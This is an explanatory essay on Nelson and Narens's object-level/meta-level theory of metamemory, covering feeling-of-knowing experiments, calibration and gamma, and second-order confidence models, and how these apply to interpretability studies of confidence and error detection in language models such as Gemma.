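# The Nelson–Narens Object-Level and Meta-Level Framework as a Template for Machine Metacognition

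## What Nelson and Narens proposed in 1990

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. A student who senses that they haven't absorbed a chapter and rereads it is doing both. Psychologists have studied metacognition most closely in memory, where it is called metamemory. Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a framework for it in *Metamemory* (1990), and most researchers in the field have adopted it, according to Koriat's review *Metacognition and Consciousness*. The framework divides thinking into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which monitors and controls the object level and holds a model of it.

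Since about 2023, researchers have applied the same vocabulary to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found no clear definition of metacognition. Many authors use the word for any model that looks over its output and revises it, though the 1990 framework requires much more.

### The puzzle about forgotten answers

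The research began with Hart (1965), *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, which asked participants general-knowledge questions such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" When participants could not recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognise it if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test, in which the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, the predictions were fairly accurate.

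Dozens of later experiments used Hart's procedure or a variant of it. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) report that the judgments are usually reliably more accurate than chance but far from perfect. They attribute some of the error to the test, because a person can pick Jupiter by luck or by ruling out the other three planets, neither of which has much to do with a feeling of knowing.

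It is hard to explain how people can judge whether something is in their memory when they cannot recall it. It is harder still because people can say "no, I couldn't recall that" in less time than a search of memory takes, so they seem to know the result of the search before making it. Hart proposed that an internal monitor checks whether the item is in the memory store, which would save a person from searching for something that is not there. Koriat calls this the direct-access view, and it is only one of the candidate explanations.

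Nelson and Narens set out to study the judgments without assuming that they were true. They compared introspection to a telescope. An early astronomer took whatever the telescope showed as a faithful view of the sky, whereas a researcher in optics examines the telescope itself, to learn what it gets right and where it distorts. They treated people's reports about their own memories in the second way, as data to explain. Their first experiment, in 1976, showed why this was wise. Participants ranked items by how well they felt they knew them, and the rankings were very consistent, both internally and on a retest, but had almost no value for predicting what the participants would recognise. For a while the two psychologists talked of a fun-house mirror, which gives the same wrong image every time. (They eventually concluded that the participants had never learned the items well enough for there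 to be much to monitor.)

A distorted report can still matter because a person may act on it. Someone who wrongly feels that a name is on the tip of the tongue will keep searching for it. Nelson and Narens built their framework around this link between what people believe about their own memories and what they do.

### The three principles

Principle 1 is that "the cognitive processes are split into two or more specifically interrelated levels." The names "object-level" and "meta-level" come from the mathematician David Hilbert, who wrote about metamathematics, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wrote about metalanguage. Nelson and Narens needed only two levels but allowed for more.

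Principle 2 is that the meta level holds a "dynamic model" of the object level, such as a mental simulation. The model is dynamic because it changes as the object level changes. For example, a student learning capital cities might keep an updated sense of which ones they remember and how well. Nelson and Narens support this principle by citing a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby about what a controller needs.

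Under Principle 3, two "dominance relations" connect the levels, control and monitoring, each defined by the direction in which information flows. In control, information flows from the meta level to the object level and changes either the state of the object-level process or the process itself. As a result, the object level starts doing something, continues, or stops. Continuing counts as an action because the situation has changed. Nelson and Narens give the example of a game player who misses an easy shot after a long run of successes, as the pressure mounts.

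In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates the meta level's model of the object level. The update may record only that nothing has changed, and perhaps the time, because the expected rate of progress depends on how long the task has been under way. The framework is deliberately asymmetric, in that the object level has no model of the meta level.

Nelson and Narens compare the two relations to a telephone handset, where speaking is control and listening is monitoring. They call the two logically independent, even if they often occur together in a human mind. A caller can still give instructions when the earpiece is dead, but can't hear the results. If the mouthpiece fails instead, the caller can listen but can't change anything. Because control alone returns no information, a working system needs a separate component for monitoring.

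The lower panel of Nelson and Narens's first figure shows three arrangements that do not qualify as meta-level/object-level relations. One has control but no feedback; a lawn sprinkler that comes on at six every morning, rain or shine, would be an example. Another, which they call "spylike", has information about the system but no control over it, like a time traveller who may not affect history. The last is a pair of department chairmen discussing their departments. Each learns from the other, but the relation is symmetric, so neither is at a meta level with regard to the other.

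Machine versions of all three are easy to find. A program that rewrites every answer once, whatever the answer was, is like the sprinkler. A language model is like the spy if its internal activity separates its right answers from its wrong ones but it answers every question anyway. Two copies of a model that comment on each other's drafts look a lot like the chairmen, unless something else in the set-up puts one in charge.

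### One student, from study to recall

The 1990 chapter asks the reader to think of a college student studying for an examination. Suppose that the subject is capital cities.

Before opening the book, the student works out how well she will need to know each item for the kind of test she expects. If the test is two weeks away, she aims higher, because she has a theory about how much she will forget. The degree of mastery she thinks she must reach now is her *norm of study*. Then she looks down the list and guesses that Paris will be easy to learn and Ouagadougou hard. Such a guess is an *ease-of-learning judgment*, a prediction about items she has not yet learned, based mostly on inference. She uses it to plan how to divide her time. Nelson and Leonesio found in 1988 that people spend longer on the items they expect to be harder.

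If the student can recall a capital while studying, she makes a *judgment of learning*, a prediction of how she will do on that item in the test. If she cannot recall it, she can make a *feeling of knowing* judgment about whether she knows it anyway or will recognise it later. She compares the result with her norm of study and stops studying the item once it reaches the norm. Until then, she gives it more time, picks a technique from her "metacognitive library" (a stock of strategies, with an estimate of how fast each one works for each kind of item), and repeats the process.

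This stopping rule works only as well as the student's judgment. In one experiment, Nelson and Leonesio told participants to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting it 100% right, but the participants later recalled only 49% of the items. Part of the reason may be that students judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, but the test will draw on long-term memory. Preliminary results from Dunlosky and Nelson suggested that judgments become more accurate if people wait a little before making them.

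In the examination, the student must name the capital of Finland. She has a quick, preliminary feeling of knowing before any answer comes to mind, and if it is strong enough, she starts a search. Nelson and Narens assume that the search itself is automatic but that she chooses the cues, for instance by going through the alphabet for the first letter. If nothing turns up, she continues only if she is willing to spend more time and her feeling of knowing is still above a threshold. Otherwise she leaves a blank, which psychologists call an omission error. The timing data fit this account, since people take longer to give up when their feeling of knowing is stronger.

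If the search does produce a candidate, the student writes it down if her confidence in it passes a different threshold. She may lower this threshold when nothing better comes to mind, or settle for an answer that is only likely to be right. If she writes "Sydney" for the capital of Australia, she has made a commission error. The link between feeling of knowing and search time disappears for these errors, which is some evidence that a separate mechanism is at work.

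There is also evidence that this output threshold can change while memory does not. Marijuana led people to give more wrong answers but did not change the proportion they recalled correctly. At high altitude on Mount Everest, people gave fewer wrong answers, again with no change in correct recall. These are about the clearest cases in the chapter of a control setting changing independently of the object-level process.

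*Retrospective confidence* is how sure the student is, after answering, that she was right. Unlike the other judgments, it concerns a response already made. People are usually overconfident, and to about the same degree drunk as sober. Nelson and Narens warn against taking the stated figure as a direct reading of what the person feels. Suppose two answers seem strong to the student, but she may give only one. She may report low confidence in it because the other could be right. If she then learns that it was wrong, she may report a *high* feeling of knowing, since the remaining answer must be correct. Retest results are consistent with this explanation. Without further study, people who had given a wrong answer got the item right the next time in 29% of cases, compared with 5% for those who had left a blank.

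Ease-of-learning judgments, judgments of learning and feelings of knowing do not correlate highly with one another, and Nelson and Narens infer that they may reflect somewhat different aspects of memory. A single test of confidence may therefore be a poor measure of a machine's metacognition as a whole.

### Discrimination, calibration and gamma

A student can be good at telling her right answers from her wrong ones and still be much too sure of all of them. Discrimination, also called resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. If the student is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers she gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

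| Question | Stated confidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% | right |
| B | 80% | right |
| C | 70% | wrong |
| D | 60% | right |
| E | 50% | wrong |

Her average confidence is 70% and she got 60% right, so she is overconfident by ten points. To measure discrimination, Nelson and Narens used the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation, which they write as G. Pair each right answer with each wrong one. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs. In five of these the right answer has the higher confidence; the exception is D against C. If *C* is the number of pairs in the proper order and *D* the number in the wrong order, then

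G = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*) = (5 − 1) / (5 + 1) ≈ 0.67.

Gamma runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no relation, and it leaves ties out. Now take ten points off each of her ratings. Her average confidence comes into line with her score and gamma stays at 0.67, because the order has not changed. If she had instead said 60% for every question, she would have been perfectly calibrated and quite unable to tell her right answers from her wrong ones. (Gamma would be undefined, since every pair would be a tie.)

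Observed gammas are often modest. In 1984, Nelson and colleagues tested 32 students and found a mean gamma of 0.29 between feeling of knowing and later recognition. This means about 65 of every 100 untied pairs were in the correct order, compared with 50 expected from guessing.

Nelson and Narens preferred gamma to *d′*, the usual measure of sensitivity in experiments on perception, because gamma requires no assumptions about how the underlying signals are distributed, can handle ties, and has an expected value that stays the same when a person becomes more or less willing to claim confidence. But they were careful about interpreting a low gamma, which may come from the person or from a set of items too similar for anyone to tell apart. Gamma was 0.00 when they compared only items that a person had ranked next to each other, and 0.77 when they compared the top and bottom items of the ranking.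 It also varied with how well people had learned the items. Four weeks after study, median gamma was 0.00 for items that people had learned until they recalled them correctly once, and 0.41 for items that they had learned until they recalled them correctly four times.

The same caution applies to language models. A model may also look good at judging its answers partly because it is good at the task. Some researchers therefore divide meta-*d′*, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, by *d′*, which measures skill at the task. Liu and colleagues describe this ratio as a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

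### From memory research to language models

Nelson and Narens discussed computers in a later chapter, *Why Investigate Metacognition?* (1994). They knew of no learning program that contained a model of itself, but they saw no obstacle to combining neural-network models with metacognitive processes. Principle 2 requires such a model, and a program could perform very well on its task without one.

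By then, computer scientists were already using the idea of a meta level in their own ways. Research on metareasoning studies how a program should decide whether further computation is worthwhile. Cognitive architectures, which are general designs for a reasoning program, include something similar. One of them, Soar, creates a subgoal when it reaches an impasse, which *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) classes as meta-level control. Rao and Advani (2026) note in *AI Training Manager* that another, MIDCA, has a distinct component that monitors and regulates the program's reasoning. Work on language models later adopted the terms. *Meta-R1* (2025) monitors a model's written reasoning through words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) turns the 1990 account of memory into a formal scheme for reasoning. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) is a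 benchmark based on the idea that monitoring and control can dissociate. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), the object level is a model's attempts at a problem, and the meta level is its assessments of those attempts together with a learned rule for acting on them. The paper presents this as an operational translation, not a literal model of human memory. Rao and Advani depart furthest from the original. Their object level is the training of one network, and their meta level is a separate language model that reads measurements from the training run and adjusts its settings. They call this metacognitive in a "functional, system-level sense" and make no claim about introspection.

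In these projects the monitoring signal may be a word in a text or a table of measurements, and the controller may be a rule or a second model. Describing which part of a system does what requires some vocabulary.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its *weights* are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that ordinarily stay fixed when people use the model. A *forward pass* is one run of the calculation from the text so far to the probabilities for the next token. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs another pass. A "reasoning model" writes out long working this way before it answers, and can take in its own earlier words as it goes.

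In practice, other software surrounds the model. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call this software the harness. It prepares the model's input, processes its answers, and runs tools such as a search engine. If the harness discards a doubtful answer and requests another, the control comes from the model and harness together, not from the model alone.

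The *activations* are the intermediate numbers a network computes during a forward pass. Unlike the weights, they differ from one text to the next, so they are the natural place to look for any information the model may have about how a particular answer is going.

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence in several ways. They can ask for it, and the model will write something like "90% sure", or they can look at the probability the model gave to its own answer. They usually express this probability as its logarithm, called a *log-probability*. If an answer's two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.4 and a log-probability of about −0.92. Logarithms are convenient because researchers can add them up over a long answer. The stated figure and the log-probability need not agree. The log-probability is also not a simple measure of confidence in a fact,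 since a model with full confidence in a fact may still divide its probability among several wordings.

A *probe* is a small statistical model that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations rather than from its output, such as whether the network's upcoming answer will be correct. If the probe succeeds on questions it has not seen before, the activations contain information related to correctness, but the network may not use that information.

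To find out whether a direction in a network's internal activity affects the model's decision to answer, researchers have to intervene. In *activation steering*, they add a vector, a list of numbers that represents such a direction, to the activations during a forward pass and observe how the output changes. Suppose a probe has found a direction that correlates with being right. If adding it makes the model decline fewer questions, that is evidence that something in that direction affects the decision to answer. The experimenter still has to rule out simpler explanations, such as that the added vector made the model more likely to write any answer at all.

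## What makes one process a level above another

Steering can show that a signal affects what a network does, but whether the signal belongs to a meta level depends on what a level is. In their 1994 chapter, Nelson and Narens defined levels by their relation to each other. One of two processes is at a meta level relative to the other if it monitors and controls the other, regardless of where either is located.

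### Courts and appeals

Nelson and Narens compare the levels to a system of courts. A court of appeal is above a trial court because it reviews the trial court's decisions and can overturn them, and this would still be true if the two shared a building. The court of appeal is also below a supreme court. Similarly, a process can be the meta level for one process and the object level for another.

The analogy also helps with the old objection that if a mind needs a monitor to know what its memory is doing, it needs another to monitor the first, and so on without end. A system can stop at any level, just as a supreme court can overturn the rulings of lower courts even though nobody reviews its own.

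Experiments can test how many levels people have. Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues gave people a visual task and asked them to judge their decisions, then to judge those judgments, and so on. People did better than chance up to at least the fourth order, called "meta-meta-meta-cognition" in the paper. This doesn't prove that people have four levels in the 1994 sense, because a judgment that changes nothing at the level below exerts no control over it.

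The ordering of levels is transitive, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. It need not rank every pair of processes. Two trial courts in different towns are neither above nor below each other, and the same could be true of the process that recalls a name and the process that recognises a face. Transitivity is an assumption, because a process might receive information about a second process but none about a third that the second monitors.

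Nelson and Narens also admit that the boundary between levels can be fuzzy. A student trying to recall the capital of Finland may come up with "Hel" and feel that she is getting close. It is hard to say whether that feeling is part of recalling the name or a judgment about how the recall is going.

### Distinct roles or distinct parts

This definition has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the levels are only roles. If one judge heard trials on Monday and appeals on Tuesday, there would still be two courts. In the same way, one language model could write an answer in one run and grade it in the next, using the same weights. On the strong reading, the levels are separate parts of the system, or at least separate codes, so that information about how the task is going takes a different form from the information used to do it.

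The relational definition requires only the weak reading. Principle 2 favours the strong one, because a model of a process is normally separate from the process. Suppose a person's confidence is just the strength of the evidence that led to the answer. Then the person is using one quantity twice, and it is hard to see what would count as the meta level's model.

This makes part of the question testable, because a quantity that someone uses twice must have the same value both times. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) worked out the implications for simple choices.

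### When a person can think she is probably wrong

A person watches dots on a screen and says whether they are drifting left or right. Let *d* be the true direction, −1 for left and +1 for right. The dots give her a noisy impression *x*, which equals *d* on average and has standard deviation σ. She answers "right" if *x* is above zero and "left" otherwise. Her confidence is the probability that her answer is correct, given the information she has.

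In a first-order model, confidence comes from the same *x* that produced the answer. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | *x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*x*/σ²)).

If σ = 1 and *x* = −0.2, the probability of "right" is 0.40, so she answers "left" with 60% confidence. With *x* = −1 she would have been 88% confident. Her confidence can't go below 50%, its value when *x* is zero, because an impression that favoured "right" would have made her answer "right".

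In a second-order model, she has another noisy impression, *y*, which has a correlation of ρ with *x*. She can't consult *x* directly when she rates her confidence. She has *y*, and she knows which answer she gave, *a*. The formula is

P(*d* | *y*, *a*) ∝ P(*d* | *y*) × P(*a* | *y*, *d*).

The first factor is how likely each direction is, given *y*. The second is how likely she was to give the answer she gave if that direction was the true one. To calculate the second factor, she has to estimate what *x* might have been. Let σ₁ be the noise in *x* and σ₂ the noise in *y*. Fleming and Daw derive in an appendix that *x* follows a normal distribution with mean *d* + ρ(σ₁/σ₂)(*y* − *d*) and standard deviation σ₁√(1 − ρ²).

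Suppose that both noises are 1, the correlation is 0.6, she has answered "left", and *y* is +1.

| True direction | Probability given *y* | Chance that she would answer "left" | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| left | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| right | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.093 |

Her confidence in "left" is 0.048 / (0.048 + 0.093), or 34%. She thinks she has probably made a mistake.

She treats her own answer as evidence. From *y* alone she would give "left" only a 12% chance, but she would have been unlikely to answer "left" if the dots were drifting right, so her answer raises that to 34%. Even when *y* is zero and favours neither direction, she is 69% confident in whatever she answered, because she knows that her answers are usually right.

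Confidence can also fall below 50% in Fleming and Daw's "postdecisional" model, in which more evidence arrives after the choice and adds to the earlier evidence, so confidence below 50% is not enough to establish a second-order model. If *x* was −0.2 and a later, independent impression is +1, her confidence in "left" falls to 17%. She still has all the information in *x*, so she learns nothing new from her answer. Of the three models, only the second-order one predicts that making a choice will itself affect confidence.

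Some evidence from people supports this. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, which Fleming and Daw reanalysed, participants saw a word and judged whether it was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who decided before rating their confidence were better at separating right decisions from wrong ones than those who rated first. The model also predicts lower overall confidence after a choice, and confidence was lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two further experiments. Metacognitive efficiency rose in both when people had information about their own action, but overall confidence fell only in the second.

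The more closely *x* and *y* are correlated, the fewer errors a person can catch. If the correlation is 1 and *x* and *y* are equally noisy, the model reduces to the first-order one. If *y* is less noisy than *x*, her confidence may be based on better information than her choice, and the ratio of meta-*d′* to *d′* can rise above 1. Fleming and Daw say they routinely see such values in experiments.

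None of this requires two parts of the brain. Fleming and Daw allow that *y* might come from a parallel pathway, from the same neurons a moment later, or from a noisy reading of *x*. They also point out that rating somebody else's decision involves the same calculation. A second-order pattern in behaviour would therefore show that choice and confidence draw on partly different information, which is more than the weak reading requires, but it would not show that they use separate machinery.

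### A network small enough to take apart

A system is easier to check for separate parts if it is small enough to inspect completely. In *Evolution of metamemory based on self-reference to own memory*, Yamato, Suzuki and Arita (2022) evolved networks of up to 16 neurons plus seven inputs on a task adapted from an experiment with monkeys. The network receives one of five patterns, such as 00001, followed by a delay with only blank inputs. In two-thirds of trials, it can then decline the memory test. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0.3, and a wrong answer earns nothing, so declining scores higher on average whenever the chance of being right is below 30%.

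The strictest criterion set by Yamato and colleagues required that the decision to decline a test rest on an internal representation of the state of the memory. One of the ten evolutionary runs produced a network that met it. After a long delay, this network was right about 35% of the time when it had to take the test. When it could choose, it took about a quarter of the tests and got 81% of those right. It would have scored about 20% on the tests it declined, the same as guessing.

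The network stores the pattern in the strengths of the connections from five input neurons to a single "core modulatory neuron" (modulatory neurons change how fast other connections learn). Two other modulatory neurons let these connections change while the pattern is shown. Their effects then cancel out, which protects the memory until noise degrades it. When it is time to choose, all five inputs receive the same constant value. The total reaching the core neuron is positive if the pattern is still stored and negative if it has decayed. A negative total makes the core neuron alter the connections to the output neuron for declining, so the network declines.

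Yamato and colleagues map this onto the 1990 framework by treating the memory as the object level, the core neuron and the connections it modulates as the meta level, and the core neuron's state as the meta level's model. That model represents only whether the memory is present.

They contrast it with a simpler network that could behave in the same way. The simpler network's decision to decline also depends on the state of the memory, but the result feeds straight into the output without being represented separately. So behaviour on this task cannot show whether the strong reading is correct. It may not even show that a network is monitoring its memory, because some networks in the group's earlier work had learned to decline patterns that were hard to remember, whatever had happened to the memory since.

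Even when every connection is known, the levels are not cleanly separated. The stored pattern is in the connections leading into the core neuron, so the memory and its monitor overlap there. The core neuron also helps select the answer during the test. Yamato and colleagues call the correspondence approximate, and it depends on what each part is doing at the time, roughly as the relational definition implies.

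### The signal after the answer

A language model is too large for this kind of tracing, so researchers look for a candidate signal and interfere with it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. The model answered a question. The researchers then gave it a text containing the question and its answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

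The line break turned out to be important. A model of this kind processes text in order, and its activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. Any information about confidence at the line break must therefore have formed before the request for a rating. (The text does open by announcing a question and an answer that the model gave earlier, so the setting is not quite an ordinary conversation.)

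Gemma processes each position through 62 layers. When Kumaran and colleagues added a "high confidence" vector at the line break, the model's stated confidence rose, and a "low confidence" vector lowered it. The effect was greatest in layers 21–25. Adding the vectors at the last position before the rating also worked, but in later layers (30–35), and adding them just after the line break had no effect. This order suggests that the model forms the confidence signal early and retrieves it when the rating is due.

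To rule out simpler explanations, they replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other trials, which dropped confidence to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations only at the line break brought some of it back. They also swapped activations at the line break between trials. The model's confidence in a question it had been sure about fell when it received activations from one it had been unsure about. Swaps between two trials of similar confidence did not have this effect, so the activations carried more than the content of a particular answer.

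Finally, they blocked the routes that carry information from one position to another. Stopping the rating position from using the question and answer directly made no more difference than a control. With a shortened instruction, stopping it from using the line break changed about 21% of ratings, against 10% for the control. With the full instruction, this had no effect, perhaps because the signal travels through the hundred or so tokens in between.

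The signal contains information beyond the log-probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. Interfering with the position that produces the first token of the answer had no effect on confidence. But the ratings were no better than log-probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for average log-probability. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

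Patching and swap experiments pointed to the same position in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. Disrupting that position alone in Magistral did not disturb the ratings, apparently because the written reasoning also contained the information.

### From confidence to catching errors

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the same signal helps a model detect its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, always taking the most probable next token, and rated its confidence. It was then shown each answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and answered the question a second time. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% on the second attempt.

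Log-probability predicted the model's yes-or-no verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. For wrong answers alone, log-probability was no better than guessing (0.48), while stated confidence reached 0.74. A probe on the activations at the line break did better than either.

The probe also partly predicted which errors the model would correct. Stated confidence was almost useless for this, with an AUROC of 0.52. The probe reached 0.61 for Gemma, a weak result, and 0.77 for Qwen. An internal signal may therefore contain information missing from the model's stated confidence.

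In a separate set of 1,000 trials, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer with averages, as before, and sensitivity to errors fell from a *d′* of 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line break alone raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. But removing only the signal at the line break, with the answer intact, had no effect. Removing the activations at the last token of the answer did severe damage in the earlier layers, and removing both did more damage in the middle layers than removing the last token alone. The two positions seem to carry overlapping copies of the signal.

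### Whether this amounts to a meta level

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that language models have a second-order confidence architecture in Fleming and Daw's sense. Their case depends on treating log-probability as the counterpart of *x*, the evidence behind the choice. This is reasonable but narrow, because an answer's log-probabilities summarise only the end of a long calculation. Earlier stages may contain information that influenced the answer but does not show up in the log-probabilities. A first-order account that included this information in the evidence could also explain more than log-probability does.

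Saying "no" to one's own answer is also weaker evidence here than in the dots example, where the favoured of two options always has at least a 50% chance of being right. A trivia question has many possible answers, and the best may have only a 30% chance, so a first-order system could correctly judge that its own best answer is probably wrong. Log-probability could not predict which wrong answers Gemma would reject, and this is stronger evidence.

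That result does not rule out the postdecisional model. The signal at the line break forms after the answer is complete, and it may reflect only further processing of the question and answer. In a language model, later positions can draw on earlier activations, so the evidence behind a choice may be available to whatever computes confidence. The failure of interventions just before the answer counts against this possibility, though only for the first token of the answer. In both of these studies, the rating or verdict always followed an answer, so a better test would copy the anagram experiment and compare confidence in a candidate answer before and after the model has made its choice.

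Even if the signal is second-order, it is part of a meta level only if it also carries information about the object-level process and something uses that information to control the process. Networks contain many signals that are distinct from the output and affect it. For example, steering a signal that represents the language of the question might turn an English reply into a French one, but that would not make the signal metacognitive.

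An experiment with planted answers makes the first of these requirements look uncertain. When Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not produced, it could reject these too. Its *d′* ranged from 2.57 for plausible wrong answers to 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. The difference arises partly because a model's own errors are the wrong answers it was most inclined to give. But a mechanism that works on anyone's answers may be checking how well an answer fits the question, without information about how the answer was produced. Fleming and Daw's calculation can be the same for oneself and for another person, so it does not show whether the mechanism uses such information.

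As for control, Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had approved. Its verdicts therefore seem to have guided its revisions. However, the researchers' script prompted it for a second answer every time, so part of the control lay outside the model. Experiments on whether a model's confidence makes it decline to answer are more directly relevant to control, as is the question of feedback between the levels.

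The weak reading fits these results fairly well. Answering and checking are different roles that the same weights fill at different times, and each role affects the other. The strong reading has less support. The signal at the line break is partly distinct from log-probability, but the removal experiments give no sign of a self-contained monitor. Error detection continued without that signal as long as the last token of the answer was intact, and that token is part of what the model is supposed to check.

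## What counts as monitoring, and whether language models do it

The planted answers did not show whether Gemma's verdicts used any information about its own processing. In Nelson and Narens's 1990 framework, this is a question about monitoring. The meta level monitors the object level only if a different object-level state would have changed the meta level's model of it.

A driver can find out how much petrol she has left by looking at the gauge or by calculating it from how far she has driven since she last filled the tank. The calculation is usually accurate, but only the gauge monitors the tank, because only the gauge would show the loss if a thief siphoned off half the petrol overnight.

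An accurate report about a mind may therefore not come from monitoring. One way to check is to compare the report with the guess of an outsider who has the same public evidence, since a passenger who knows the mileage can do the driver's calculation just as well. If the person reporting is more accurate than the outsider, she has *privileged access*, meaning information about her own states that the outsider lacks. Another way is to change the state without changing the public evidence, as the thief did, and see whether the report changes.

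Neither check requires the report to be accurate. In keeping with their telescope analogy, Nelson and Narens expected reports to omit some of what is in memory and to include things that are not there, and their group found examples of both.

Jameson and colleagues showed people a question they had failed to answer and very briefly flashed either the right answer or nonsense. People then recalled the answer 28% of the time after the right answer and 10% after nonsense, but their feeling of knowing was about the same (5.4 and 5.2 on the rating scale). New information had entered memory, but their feeling of knowing did not reflect it. In an experiment by Nelson and Gilispie, students learned paired items until they had recalled each one either once or five times. Weeks later they guessed how often they had recalled each item, and their feeling of knowing matched these guesses more closely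 than the actual number. It was stronger for items they had recalled once but thought they had recalled five times than for items they had recalled five times but thought they had recalled once.

### The Target, the Observer and the Judge

Nelson, Narens, Jameson and Leonesio tested for privileged access by having three people make the same prediction. One of them, the Target, answered general-knowledge questions on a computer until she had missed 15. She then ranked those 15 by how strongly she felt she knew each answer.

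The Observer sat in the room while the Target answered. He could see her face, how long she paused, what she typed and how well she did on related questions. He then went to another room and ranked the same 15 questions by how likely she was to recognise the correct answer. The Judge ranked the questions by the same criterion without seeing the Target or her answers. Finally, the Target took a multiple-choice test on the questions.

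The Judge could use only a general sense of which questions are hard. The Observer could also notice whether the Target had thought for a long time or come close to the answer. The Target had all this information and perhaps some that was private, such as a memory of having learned the answer in high school. Nelson and Narens therefore expected the Target to predict best and the Judge worst.

All three did better than chance, and their accuracy followed the expected order. The Target was significantly more accurate than the Judge. The Observer's accuracy was between theirs and did not differ significantly from either. Because accuracy was rather low, the researchers ran a second experiment with a wider range of questions, eight options per question in the final test, and the Observer behind a one-way mirror. Accuracy rose, and the pattern was the same.

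Nelson and Narens concluded that people have "idiosyncratic information" about their own memories that helps them predict their performance. The Target's lead over the Judge supports this, but the Judge lacked public evidence as well as private evidence. The comparison with the Observer is therefore the fairer test of privileged access, and the Target's lead there was not significant in either experiment. The experiments may have been too small to show a real difference, or an attentive onlooker may be able to pick up most of what a person knows about her own failed attempts to remember.

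### A public statistic that predicts better

In 1986, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues compared three ways of predicting which unrecalled answers a person would later get right.

| Basis of the prediction | Gamma | Untied pairs in the right order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of other people's predictions about themselves | 0.12 | 56% |
| The person's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| How often people in general recall the answer | 0.38 | 69% |

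A person's own feeling of knowing predicted her memory performance significantly better than her peers' predictions did, so it contained some information specific to her. But it was significantly less accurate than the general recall rate, which can be found without knowing anything about her.

The researchers tried several ways of getting people to estimate the recall rate and use it, but none made their judgments more accurate. People may be bad at guessing how many others know something they can't recall themselves. In a later experiment, Calogero gave people the actual rates as they made their judgments. Their gamma was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for people without the rates, but the rates alone would have given 0.55. On these figures, people's own feelings add little once they have the recall rates.

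A language model could have information about its own state and still predict which questions it will answer correctly less accurately than a table of question difficulty would. It could also match the table without any such information, if training had taught it which kinds of question are hard.

### Reading memory or inferring from cues

Hart's monitor would read the memory store directly, but many psychologists now think that people infer what they know from cues. Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describe two versions of this view for the feeling of knowing.

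In Reder's version, the cue is how familiar the question seems. If people have recently seen some of the words in a question, their quick feeling of knowing goes up, but they are no more likely to recall or recognise the answer. Reder and Ritter found the same with arithmetic when they had people decide quickly whether they could retrieve the answer to a problem or would have to compute it. The more often people had seen parts of the problem, the more often they claimed to know the answer, whether or not they did.

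In Koriat's version, the cue is how much comes to mind. He had people study nonsense strings of letters, recall as many letters as they could, and judge whether they would recognise the whole string. Their feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters they recalled, whether right or wrong, and with how quickly the letters came. The judgments are usually accurate because most of what comes to mind is right. But for questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", where most of what comes to mind is wrong, Koriat found that the feeling of knowing was negatively correlated with later recognition.

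Judgments of learning show similar lapses. Koriat, Bjork and colleagues told learners to expect a test immediately, after a day or after a week. Recall fell steeply with the delay, but the learners' predictions were the same for all three. Other people were asked how many words such learners would remember after each delay, and their estimates were very close to the true figures. They did better because they relied on a theory of forgetting, while the learners relied on how easy the words felt.

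Inference from cues can still count as monitoring. The letters that come to mind when a person tries to remember an answer are part of the current state of recall, and her judgment changes when they do. She is monitoring her attempt to remember rather than the stored memory. She can have privileged access to the cues, because no observer sees the letters in her head, but not to the information she fails to retrieve. Familiarity is a more doubtful case, because it reflects her past encounters with the words of the question and may carry no information about how her search for the answer is going.

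### Reports of temperature

A language model has plenty of cues too, including the wording of the question and everything it has already written. It can use them even to report its *temperature*, the setting that controls how often the software picks a less probable token. Temperature takes effect after each forward pass, so the model can learn about it only from the resulting text.

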